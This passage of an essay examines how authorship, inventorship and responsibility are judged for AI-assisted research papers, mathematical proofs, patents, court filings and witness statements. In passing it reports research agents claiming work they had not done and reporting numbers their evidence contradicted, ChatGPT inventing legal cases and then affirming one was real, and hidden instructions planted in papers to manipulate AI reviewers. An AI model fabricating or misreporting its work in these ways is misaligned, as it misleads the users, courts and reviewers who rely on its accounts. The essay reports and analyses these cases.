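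Bianchi and colleagues think the drop from 23.3% among all submissions to 14.9% among accepted papers suggests that better papers had more human involvement. This evidence is weak because the difference is only about four papers: 14.9% of the 48 accepted papers is about seven, and 23.3% would have been about eleven. The share of papers in which AI did most of the work at every stage hardly changed.

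The grades show how a person and an AI divided the work, which an author list does not. A journal will print a person's name whether that person devised the hypothesis and left the rest to an agent, or left the hypothesis to the agent too. At Agents4Science, the first paper would have an A in the hypothesis column and the second a D.

Bianchi and colleagues do not specify what the percentages measure. Suppose a researcher spends a week thinking about a hypothesis, and an agent then generates 200 alternatives in an hour, one of which the researcher adopts. The hypothesis was almost entirely human if measured by time, but almost entirely AI if measured by the number of ideas. The two middle grades are also very wide. A researcher who wrote nearly half the text and one who rewrote one paragraph in fifteen could both report a C for writing.

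On the conference website, Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* adds the four grades into an autonomy score out of 12, which implies three points for a D and presumably none for an A. A paper with four Cs would score 8, as would one with an A for the hypothesis, Ds for the experiment and analysis, and a C for the writing. In the first case a person may have worked on every stage, while in the second a person supplied the whole idea and then did very little. The separate grades are useful because they show this difference, which the total does not.

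### Did anyone check the grades?

Bianchi and colleagues describe several checks on the papers but none on the grades. They built a program that searched the web for every reference, and only 111 papers, about 44%, had no references flagged. A second program looked for hidden instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers and found them in two papers. The website also lists automated audits of the submitted code.

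The submitters themselves reported many errors, including invented references, faulty code, and strong claims that the models based on weak evidence. Some said the ideas lacked "deep domain expertise". The AI reviewers caught some mistakes, including a statistic that was 0.0148 in a paper's text and 0.005 in a table. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro called one paper "technically flawless", although the human reviewer suspected that it included only the favourable results.

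These checks provide little evidence of who did the work. Submitters also had a reason to exaggerate AI's share, since the conference would not accept human-led research, whereas at most journals researchers are tempted to understate it. Even so, the results show some honesty, because more than 40% of submitters gave a person at least half the credit for at least one stage.

The organisers published the papers, reviews and checklists, so somebody could test the grades indirectly. If people really did more of the writing in papers graded A or B for writing, those papers might contain fewer invented references. This test would be weak because invented references are poor evidence of who wrote the rest of a paper. Records of the agents' sessions would be better evidence, although they would not show what a researcher worked out on paper beforehand.

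Independent graders might also disagree with each other. In *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, a second person re-coded ten of the systems. The two coders agreed on how autonomous a system was in only 50% of cases, compared with 90% on which materials its developers had released. The sample is small, and describing a system is a different task from grading a paper, but the survey treats autonomy as only a coarse label.

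A grader also cannot rely on the paper's account of how the research was done. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents on 15 research problems, and 114 of the 135 submissions failed its integrity checks. In 90 submissions the paper did not match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and 68 included claims of work that the agent had not completed. A person who signs such a paper has a lot to check, and an agent's description of its human co-author's work would need checking too.

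### Proofs that nobody had understood

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in 372 groups. The company had given an internal model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The release included a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of problems that no known method solves quickly.

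OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, lists only "OpenAI" as its author. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, repeats the repository's description, which attributes the manuscripts to an unreleased OpenAI model.

It is much harder to tell what people did. OpenAI published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, statistics on the problems it had attempted, and estimates of computing effort, which averaged about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result. Its announcement does not mention the prompts, which may matter most for deciding credit. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code" (a way of representing information so that errors show up). If the prompt only stated the conjecture, the model came up with the code. But if someone at OpenAI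 had suggested looking for such a code, even a one-sentence suggestion would have been a large contribution.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reported the next day that almost nobody yet understood any of the proofs. His wife, Moshkovitz, told him that the Unique Games paper was impossible to read without AI help. Its citations were often irrelevant, and she had to ask OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to piece together two basic claims about the construction from passages scattered across the paper.

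Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) recounts how three other computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own before the rumoured AI proof appeared. Mathematicians usually credit whoever proves a result first, so people who have worked on a problem for years can lose that credit when a model solves it in a few hours, even if no person receives the credit instead.

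### What Lean checks

The Unique Games proof has a version in Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs that a computer checks. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) uses a definition that goes back to the mathematician David Hilbert, in which a formal proof is a list of statements. Each statement must be an axiom or follow from two earlier ones, A and "A implies the new statement". Lean's logic differs in its details, but it also reduces a proof to small steps that a program can check. If every step passes, the theorem follows from the axioms, whether or not anyone understands why.

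Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* that OpenAI added further results on 26 October, including a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Another was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's announcement of the results dates the proof to 18 October and its Lean version to 19 October. Human referees can spend months on a long proof and sometimes miss errors.

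Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that a person still has to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. Subtraction in Lean shows how the two can differ. With natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0, because −2 is not a natural number. Lean will therefore accept a proof that *a* − *b* is never negative when *a* and *b* are natural numbers. The proof is valid, but a reader who took the minus sign in its ordinary sense would believe something false.

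Errors of this kind are hard to find inside a long proof, but a specialist can look for them by reading just the theorem and the definitions it uses, without following the argument. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine mathematicians who advise AI companies without pay, wants companies to make this easier. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the group asks for a "challenge file", which states the theorem separately so that software can compare it with what the proof establishes. It also asks companies to link the formal proof to the written paper and to say whether the formal version assumes any standard results without proving them.

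Not every paper in OpenAI's release has a Lean version, and according to the repository, "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Somebody has to check the arguments in those papers. Formal checking also doesn't cover most of the research at Agents4Science. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions, but not that an experiment took place or that a table reports what the code produced.

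### Who answers for a proof nobody understands?

AGMAI describes a long-standing norm that mathematicians understand the arguments in their papers, have verified them themselves and take full responsibility for them. This norm is stricter than the ICMJE criteria, which let authors rely on colleagues for parts of a paper. Authors can now use Lean to verify a proof they don't understand, so meeting one part of the norm no longer means meeting all three.

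After receiving more than 600 replies from mathematicians, AGMAI recommended treating papers differently depending on whether anyone understands them. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, that person should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. AGMAI doesn't require this mathematician to have found the proof. Someone who spent a year learning a proof that an AI system produced could presumably submit it to a journal, with suitable disclosure.

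If nobody understands the paper yet, AGMAI recommends that the company deposit it in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, rather than directing it to a journal. The company should also search the literature for earlier ideas and have a model write a readable version. For each result, it should publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost, and explain how AI came to work on the problem. For a large release, it should also report how many comparable problems the models failed to solve.

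OpenAI followed these recommendations only in part. It released the papers through its own GitHub repository, though it said it was exploring alternatives hosted by the mathematical community. Its ten summaries cover a small fraction of the results. It also promised to pay for workshops and conferences on the major proofs, events that AGMAI had asked companies to support.

A record like the one AGMAI wants would be far more informative than an author list. A yes-or-no authorship rule would leave the Unique Games paper with no author, just like any other paper that nobody understands, including one with no formal proof. AGMAI's record would distinguish the Unique Games paper from one with no formal proof, and would let readers see whether the prompt contained a mathematical idea. It would still omit ideas that entered by other routes, such as through the people who trained the model on particular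 kinds of problem.

OpenAI can take some of the responsibility that a chatbot cannot. It can correct a paper and pay experts to study it, and its reputation can suffer if the paper is wrong. But AGMAI also expects authors to explain important results at seminars and answer questions from colleagues, and a company can't send anyone to do that if no employee understands the proof. In that case, the company takes responsibility mostly by paying other people to find out what the model did.

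Some mathematicians reject the arrangement altogether. In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Before the release, the International Mathematical Union had endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, whose recommendations include disclosing AI use, crediting earlier research properly and examining AI proofs more closely, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*.

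On 20 November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic announced an AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics said that no human could reasonably claim to understand the Lean proof or be responsible for it, and that no mathematician could confirm "with full certainty" that it was correct.

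The point about certainty is the weaker one, because few refereed proofs would meet that standard, and a Lean proof with a carefully checked statement comes closer than most. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede share the association's concern about understanding, but even they accept that human proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. They argue that a real proof has to be something people can share, follow and learn from.

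This is partly a dispute about the word "proof", since the definition doesn't affect whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true. Understanding a proof has practical value because mathematicians reuse its methods to solve other problems. But that understanding can come later, as Moshkovitz's first attempts to read the Unique Games paper suggest. The association's claim about responsibility also goes too far, because a person who had checked the formal statement, the definitions and the assumptions could reasonably answer for the theorem's truth, though not for an explanation of why it is true.

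### Crediting only what AI could not do

A single author list is also a poor fit when a person works closely with the model. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, imagines someone who uses hundreds or thousands of prompts to get a proof of an open problem. The person chooses the problem, guides the search and selects the final argument, while the AI system writes the mathematics. Trombetti has built a website where mathematicians can examine and correct such proofs and work out who deserves credit for what.

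In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes that evaluators subtract everything standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and give credit for what remains. That might be the choice of problem, a decisive observation, a new concept or the organisation of a theory. Guo would also credit a person for taking mathematical responsibility.

Guo's rule would stop people from earning credit for routine work that a model could do in minutes. But it measures how scarce a contribution is, not how much the person directed the research. A mathematician who proved every lemma without AI would have directed all of it and might get credit for very little. The score would also fall each time a company released a better model, even though who did what would stay the same. To apply the rule consistently, evaluators would have to agree on which model to use, how long to run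 it and what to put in the prompt, since a good prompt may contain the decisive observation.

In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) makes the more modest proposal that journals and conferences require detailed statements of how authors used AI. His own essay includes one, in which he says he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find and check facts, search for legal precedents, recall words from their definitions and help with the bibliography, and wrote all the text himself. Readers can see from such a statement which tasks to worry about, which they can't from a grade of C or D. But it gives no proportions, so it is harder to turn into a score, and readers have to trust it, as they did the grades at Agents4Science.

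### The patent office changes its test

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) accepts only people as inventors. Its February 2024 guidance on inventions made with AI borrowed a test from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a case about joint inventors. Squire Patton Boggs' *New Inventorship Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) sets out the test's three factors. An inventor must contribute significantly to the conception of the invention or to its reduction to practice, which usually means making it work. The contribution must not be insignificant in quality relative to the whole invention. The person must also do more than explain well-known concepts or the current state of the art.

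On 26 November 2025 the Office withdrew this guidance entirely. USPTO's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025) says that the same legal standard applies to every invention, with or without AI. Goodwin's *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) explains that the Pannu factors now apply only when several people may be joint inventors. An AI system can't be a joint inventor, so the factors don't apply to a person who works alone with one. The Office treats the system as a tool "analogous to laboratory equipment", as quoted in Jones Day's *USPTO Revises Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship* (2025).

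The person must instead pass the conception test. American patent law defines conception as the formation in the inventor's mind of a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention", as it will later be used in practice. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr*, a 1994 case about the HIV drug AZT, a federal appeals court explained that the inventor must have a specific solution to the problem, not just a general goal or research plan. The idea must also be complete enough for someone with ordinary skill to carry it out without extensive research.

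The inventor does not need to know that the idea will work. Scientists at Burroughs Wellcome had the idea of using AZT to treat HIV before government researchers tested the drug against the virus. For most of the patents in the case, the court held that the company's scientists had already conceived the invention and that the later tests only confirmed that it worked.

The test applies to each part of an invention. A patent's claims list the features it protects, and Mondaq's *USPTO Publishes New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* advises applicants to ensure that at least one human conceived every feature. This makes patent law more precise than a yes-or-no authorship rule. If a person conceived the first three features of a device and the AI system supplied the fourth, the fourth would be the problem under the test.

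### A result nobody foresaw

Suppose a chemist asks an AI agent for a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme. The agent proposes one with a structure that no chemist had considered. The chemist reads and understands the output, has the molecule made and finds that it works.

Before the agent ran, she had only a goal, so she had not conceived the molecule. Afterwards she had a complete and specific idea of it, but it is unclear whether she formed that idea or received it. According to AIPPI's *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, even if an AI system produces the invention by itself, nobody is an inventor unless a human "forms the definite and permanent idea" of each claimed feature. Whether she is an inventor therefore depends on what counts as forming an idea.

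The chemist could point to *Amgen v. Chugai*, a 1991 case about the gene for a hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. The court held that researchers could not conceive of the gene until they had isolated it, because they could not have described it before then. People can therefore conceive something by discovering it, without predicting it. She might argue that if an AI system is only laboratory equipment, reading its output is like reading the result of an experiment.

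The comparison has a weakness because the researchers who isolated the gene had worked out how to find it, and their equipment did not propose a solution. By contrast, the chemist's agent chose the structure that the patent would protect. If understanding the output were enough, the first person to read it could become the inventor. Similarly, mathematicians would not credit the first person to understand the Unique Games proof with proving the conjecture.

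So on the more natural reading she fails the test, and the molecule has no inventor. The Office's 2024 guidance dealt with this more directly. Under it, recognising an AI system's output as an invention was not necessarily enough, particularly if others in the field would see its usefulness, but a person who significantly changed the output could qualify. The Office has since withdrawn that guidance, which was its clearest answer to a question that now comes up more often because of AI agents. The Office's guidance also doesn't bind the courts, which have yet to settle the point.

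A researcher would have a better claim to credit if she had designed most of the molecule herself and asked the AI agent to check it. A dated notebook or an early prompt could show this if it contained the structure before the agent produced it. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) advises companies to document what their employees contributed. The order of events is easier to check than the percentage she contributed, but only if the records are complete. If she had copied the structure into her notebook from a different chatbot, and that conversation was missing from the records, the notebook would make it look as though she had designed the molecule.

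The conception test also disregards almost everything a person does after having the idea. A chemist who conceived the whole molecule would still be the inventor if she left an agent to run the experiments for months without looking at them. Supervising the experiments would not make someone an inventor, even if they watched every step, corrected the agent's mistakes and stopped a dangerous reaction.

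## Court rules on filings and witness statements drafted with AI

Judges expect the lawyer who signs a filing to have checked it, but they rarely need to know whether a person or an AI system wrote it. These priorities are almost the opposite of those in patent law, where having the idea matters and checking the work afterwards does not. The judges are applying the verification test, which is whether a person checked the work before relying on it or submitting it. Witnesses face a different test, because a court wants to know what they remember.

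### The invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the case because Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. On 1 March 2023, his lawyers filed a response citing several court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

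In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel (2023) writes that Steven Schwartz researched and wrote the response, but his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. Schwartz normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of search engine. He first asked it to argue that an airline's bankruptcy paused the time limit, then asked for cases supporting the argument.

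ChatGPT gave Schwartz summaries and excerpts of cases but never a full decision. He found two of the cases in the research service, but he didn't tell the court that he couldn't find another, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*.

LoDuca checked the response for flow and large grammatical errors. He read none of the cases, trusting Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish", and reading just the start of the case might have been enough to alarm LoDuca. It begins as a claim over the death of George Varghese, then becomes a claim by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had turned away from an overbooked flight.

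On 15 March, Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their filing to Schwartz without reading it. In April, Castel ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions. Schwartz collected excerpts and prepared an affidavit, a sworn written statement, which LoDuca looked over and signed. LoDuca and Schwartz did not admit what had happened until 25 May, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be sanctioned.

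Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. He also made them send his ruling to Mata and to every judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of a decision. He did not order an apology, because he thought a compelled apology would not be sincere. The penalty was largely for what the lawyers did after the first filing. Castel wrote that the case would have looked quite different if they had told the truth soon after Avianca raised its doubts.

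### What counts as a reasonable inquiry

The main rule the lawyers broke, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, is older than generative AI. Anyone who signs or files a document in a federal civil case certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, to the best of their knowledge "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The duty also applies to people without lawyers, and it continues after filing. A lawyer who keeps relying on an argument after learning it has no merit can therefore break the rule too.

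Rule 11 does not require the person who signs a document to have written it. Castel noted that good lawyers get help from junior colleagues, law students and databases, and he saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. LoDuca thought another lawyer had written the response, and his failure to check the cases would have been the same if Schwartz had made them up himself. A lawyer who had ChatGPT draft the whole document and then read every case could have complied with the rule.

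How much checking is reasonable depends on the circumstances. Castel held it against LoDuca that he knew Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law. He contrasted LoDuca with a junior lawyer in an earlier case, *Braun v. Zhiguo Fu*, whom the court did not sanction for signing a complaint that falsely described the client as a shareholder. That lawyer had relied on the client's signed confirmation, a partner's conversations with the client and the firm's files, and had no apparent reason to doubt them.

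Because Castel had raised the question of sanctions himself, precedent allowed him to impose them only for bad faith. He found that signing the response after making no inquiry was bad faith, while a poor inquiry might have been merely unreasonable. If Avianca had asked for the sanctions, unreasonable conduct would have been enough, but Mata's lawyers would first have had 21 days to withdraw or correct the document.

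A check must also be able to find the mistake. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available in the main legal databases. This reply was almost no evidence that the case was real, because it came from the same system that had generated the fake case. He also gave inconsistent accounts of the exchange, first presenting it as a reason he had trusted the citations and later saying that it had confirmed his suspicions about ChatGPT.

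### Special certificates or existing duties

After *Mata*, some American judges began to require lawyers to make a statement about AI. *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report by the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, quotes a 2024 rule from the Northern District of Texas. The rule requires lawyers who prepare a brief with generative AI to disclose this on the first page. The judge can then ask which parts they prepared with it.

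In May 2025, Magistrate Judge José Arteaga in Pennsylvania began requiring anyone who uses generative AI for a filing in his cases to disclose it. They must name the tool, explain how they used it and identify the passages that contain AI-generated content. They must also certify that they have verified every citation to the law or the record.

In November 2023, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed that all lawyers appearing before it certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had reviewed the output for accuracy. The court dropped the proposal in June 2024 after receiving comments. Canada's Federal Court introduced a declaration for documents with AI-generated content in December 2023.

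The last part of Arteaga's order mostly repeats what Rule 11 already requires. The other parts give the judge new information about where AI-generated text might need a closer look, but they don't show whether anyone checked it. LoDuca declared under penalty of perjury that the first filing was true and swore to the later affidavit, both without checking, so he might well have signed an AI certificate too. A certificate could still have helped if it had prompted him to ask whether Schwartz had used AI.

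In February 2026, the Civil Justice Council's working group proposed that a document setting out a party's case or legal arguments should need no AI declaration as long as it names the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. The group expected it to become hard to tell when lawyers had used AI, because legal software increasingly includes it. It also worried that declarations would prompt more questions and delay cases.

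The group also objected that making lawyers name their tools might lead people to think responsibility had moved from the lawyer to the software. Its final report, published on 29 October 2026, rejected a general requirement to name the tools, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. Carolino (2026) reports in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* that the group also decided against making parties ask for permission to use AI. It wants the committee that writes the civil court rules to clarify the existing duties and penalties in a practice direction (a set of supplementary instructions).

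Scientific journals have mostly chosen disclosure of AI use, but courts need it less. Opposing lawyers are paid to find mistakes in a brief, and a lawyer who misleads a court can lose the right to practise.

Since 1 September 2026, people who present documents to Ireland's High Court and Court of Appeal have had to verify them. They must disclose AI use in most of these documents only if the court directs them to, as Irish Legal News explains in *New practice directions on the use of gen AI in courts*. Northern Ireland's top judge signed a similar direction on 23 November 2026, and it takes effect on 6 January 2027. Keers, in *Where the burden falls, Northern Ireland's new AI Practice Direction*, welcomes its starting point that whoever signs, files or relies on material is responsible for it. People who prepare legal arguments there will have an express duty to verify them but will not have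 to make an AI declaration.

The Supreme Court of New South Wales combines the two approaches. According to the Civil Justice Council, anyone there who uses AI to prepare written submissions must state in the submissions that they have verified each authority's existence, accuracy and relevance. Relevance takes the most work to verify, because a lawyer has to read the case to confirm it.

### How the penalties have grown

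Judges have since imposed harsher penalties than the $5,000 fine in *Mata*. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, decided in July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over citations that ChatGPT had invented. She publicly reprimanded them and referred them to the state bar, reasoning that fines and embarrassment had not been enough to deter others.

In England, the High Court dealt with invented citations in *Ayinde v. London Borough of Haringey* in June 2025. Its ruling also covered a second case, in which a solicitor, like LoDuca, had relied on another person's work without checking it. That work was legal research by his own client. The judges set out the penalties available to them, which the Civil Justice Council lists. They range from a public admonition through costs orders, striking out a case, referral to a regulator and contempt proceedings to referral to the police.

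In March 2026, Ireland's Court of Appeal criticised the former journalist Gemma O'Doherty for her use of AI in a defamation appeal, The Journal reports. The court still refused to strike out the proceedings, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Practice Direction HC142* (2026). Mondaq's *Apparent obligation on litigation parties to disclose use of AI* reads the decision as adding a duty to tell the court and the other side about AI research. The practice directions that followed are less strict about disclosure, but they warn that people who break them may have to pay costs, have their documents rejected or, in some cases, have their claim or defence struck out.

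The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of cases in which a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that someone relied on material invented by AI. A rising count could mean that lawyers are checking less, that more people are using AI, or that judges and opponents have become better at spotting fakes. The database leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed.

### What a citation check misses

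Courts can check for false citations as easily as journals can check for invented references. Two people who search a legal database for *Varghese* will agree that it isn't there, even if neither knows any aviation law.

Checking whether a real case supports the argument takes more work than checking whether it exists. The response in *Mata* also cited some real decisions. Castel found that only one fully supported the point for which the lawyers had cited it, and another did so in part. A program that only confirmed that each case existed would have passed all of these decisions, so someone had to read them and compare them with the response to find the mistakes.

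Weak reasoning is even harder to catch. Suppose a lawyer asks an AI agent to write a 20-page brief. The citations are real and the quotations are accurate, but the brief spends most of its length on a minor point and leaves out the client's best argument. The lawyer runs a program to confirm the citations, glances at the first page and signs. The client loses, and the judge has little reason to suspect that AI wrote the brief, because lawyers were writing mediocre briefs long before ChatGPT.

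Rule 11 gives the court little reason to investigate. As Castel explained, a judge can't impose sanctions for a legal statement that is merely incorrect, and an argument that is unlikely to succeed is not necessarily improper. This tolerance makes sense because lawyers sometimes have to argue that the law should change, and they might stop trying if judges punished every argument that failed. But it also means a lawyer who reviewed nothing can look the same as one who read everything and made a poor decision.

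The client might be the first to suspect something, for instance after a second lawyer points out the missing argument. Even then, the client would have trouble proving that the first lawyer never considered it, since lawyers often leave arguments out for tactical reasons.

Courts can investigate thoroughly once they become suspicious. In *Mata*, Judge Castel obtained Schwartz's prompts and ChatGPT's replies, and questioned Schwartz and LoDuca under oath. He learned far more about who had read what than a journal normally learns about its authors. But he held the hearing because the citations were false. If all of them had been real, LoDuca could have checked just as little and probably nobody would have asked.

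Invented cases will become a less useful warning sign as lawyers adopt software that removes them, just as with invented references in journal bibliographies. But judges and opponents will waste less time looking for cases that don't exist.

The test is also harder on people who represent themselves. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, quoted by the Civil Justice Council, says that a chatbot may be these litigants' only source of advice and that they rarely have the skills to verify what it tells them. It advises judges to ask them what they checked and to remind them that they are responsible for what they submit. Keers criticises Northern Ireland's direction for giving people without lawyers the same duties as everyone else, though they may not have the means to carry them out. An invented citation in their filings may show that they did not know how to check, rather than that they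 did not bother.

### When a lawyer directs the client

*United States v. Heppner* also concerned human direction, in this case whether a lawyer had directed a client to use AI. Bradley Heppner was under investigation for securities fraud. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) recounts that, after hiring lawyers, he used Anthropic's Claude to write reports on possible defence strategies, which he later gave to the lawyers. Agents who searched his home seized devices containing about 31 documents that recorded his exchanges with Claude, and the government wanted to read those documents.

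Heppner relied on two protections. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between clients and lawyers made to obtain or provide legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material prepared for a lawsuit, largely so that an opponent can't take advantage of a lawyer's thinking. In *Memorandum*, Judge Rakoff (2026) explains that he ruled for the government on 10 February 2026 because neither protection applied.

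Heppner's lawyers had conceded that they "did not direct" him to use Claude, which mattered to both his privilege and work-product claims. JD Supra's *SDNY Rejects Privilege and Work Product* explains that, without such direction, Rakoff asked whether Heppner had meant to get legal advice from Claude itself, which tells users it does not provide legal advice. Giving the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. On work product, EDRM's *A Practical Control Decision Rejects the Legal Right Standard* (2026) quotes the lawyers' confirmation that Heppner had prepared the documents "on his own volition".

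How closely Heppner directed Claude did not matter, because even a long, detailed prompt for every paragraph would not have made the documents his lawyers' idea. His claim would have been stronger if a lawyer had told him to have Claude summarise the events, even if he had then typed one vague sentence and accepted the result. An email from the lawyer could prove that instruction, but it would not show how much a person had shaped the text.

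Other courts may give a lawyer's direction less weight. A week before Rakoff issued his written reasons, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different conclusion in *Warner*. Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* (2026) describes the two decisions as the first on whether an opponent can obtain material generated with a publicly available AI tool.

### Why a witness must use their own words

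In an English civil trial, a witness's written statement usually replaces the account they would otherwise give in answer to their own lawyer's questions. The court reads it to learn what the witness saw or heard, and how sure they are. The court therefore applies an own-work test, considering whether the work shows the person's own knowledge, memory or ability. Checking a statement drafted with AI is not enough to meet this test.

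Suppose a cyclist who was in a crash thinks the van was already turning, but she was looking at the traffic lights. She asks a chatbot to tidy up her notes, and it writes that the van turned across her path. She reads the sentence, thinks it sounds about right and signs. She has checked the statement and may honestly believe it, but it leaves out where she was looking, so the court doesn't know. After reading the more confident version several times, she may also come to remember the crash that way.

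A better-written brief can help a judge understand an argument, and it matters little who improved the writing. But improving a witness's prose can remove the hesitations that show how far to trust the witness's memory. The Civil Justice Council's interim report therefore treated trial statements much more strictly than lawyers' arguments. It cited existing English rules that a statement should be in the witness's own words if practicable. In the business courts, a lawyer may draft a trial statement but must take its content from a record or notes of what the witness said.

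A Civil Justice Council working group proposed that lawyers declare they had not used AI to generate the content of a trial statement, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence. Lawyers could still use AI for transcription. Local Government Lawyer reports in *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* that some respondents to the consultation feared AI could change evidence in ways that are not immediately obvious. The group noted that many of these concerns were not new and considered whether existing safeguards, such as cross-examination, might be enough.

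In its final report, the group moved the declaration from the lawyer to the witness. Witnesses of fact, who testify about what happened, would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statements. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) quotes the group as saying it was concerned with the result of using AI, not the use itself. A lawyer who signs a statement would have to make the declaration only when giving evidence as a witness of fact. The rule committee now has the recommendations.

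Lawyers told Law360, in *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*, that the word "influenced" might cover even routine preparation and research. If the cyclist asked a chatbot how long a van takes to stop and then described the van's speed differently, she might be unable to make the declaration honestly, even if she wrote every word of the statement herself.

A narrower word than "influenced", such as "generated", would not cover evidence shaped by an AI interviewer's questions. The software could ask the witness "How fast was the van going when it cut in front of you?" and transcribe her answer perfectly. It would not have generated any of her evidence, but the question presupposes that the van cut in front of her. Under English rules for the business courts, lawyers should already avoid leading questions for this reason. "Influenced" covers the AI interviewer, but it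 leaves unclear what else the witness has to worry about.

Ireland uses narrower wording. DSBA's *New High Court Practice Direction HC142* (2026) describes a practice direction, in effect since September 2026, that requires witnesses to declare that generative AI has not been used to generate the substantive content of their statement. The declaration covers the same list of changes as the English interim proposal, including rephrasing. Witnesses must also declare that the statement reflects their "personal knowledge, recollection and evidence". New South Wales also requires witness statements to declare that AI was not used to generate their content.

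These declarations cover only AI, but lawyers have long rewritten witnesses' accounts. In the English business courts, a lawyer who helps with a trial statement must sign a certificate about how it was prepared, but the general civil rules don't require one. If the committee adopts the new declaration and changes nothing else, a witness in an ordinary case would have to declare that no chatbot reworded their statement, but wouldn't have to mention a solicitor's rewording. Either kind of rewording could remove the cyclist's doubts, though a solicitor has professional duties and can lose their job for breaking them.

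Courts also treat expert witnesses differently, because they want an expert's opinion and reasoning rather than a memory of an event. Experts may include AI-generated material if they explain it. The Civil Justice Council cites a survey of 525 experts, 20% of whom had used AI in that role. It also cites an American case, *Kohls v. Ellison*, in which an expert who drafted a report with AI accidentally submitted misinformation. The final English report recommends that experts disclose enough about their use of AI for opponents and the court to test the evidence.

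The declaration for ordinary witnesses is harder to check. The interim report acknowledged that a statement prepared with AI could mislead the court unless someone has to keep notes or a recording of the interview. A recording would let the other side compare what the cyclist first said with what she signed, but it would not show what she had read beforehand.

Without one, the opposing lawyer can still question her in court. The lawyer might ask her to describe the crash without looking at her statement, or to explain what she meant by a particular phrase. If she says she was watching the lights, the judge will learn what the statement left out. But if she has read the chatbot's version often enough to believe it, she may repeat it confidently. Even a witness who wrote every word alone may have forgotten the details by the time of the trial.

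## How schools and universities judge whether a student did the work

Schools apply the own-work test to most of what students hand in, because the teacher wants to learn what the student knows or can do. Carefully checking an AI system's text and agreeing with it is therefore not enough, just as it is not enough for a witness statement. A lawyer can cross-examine a witness, but most students get a mark without anyone asking how they did the work.

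### Fifty-two minutes in the document

In *Harris v. Adams*, the parents of a student at Hingham High School in Massachusetts sued school officials for punishing him over his use of AI. *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Levenson, 2024) sets out the facts as they appeared early in the case, and calls the student RNH.

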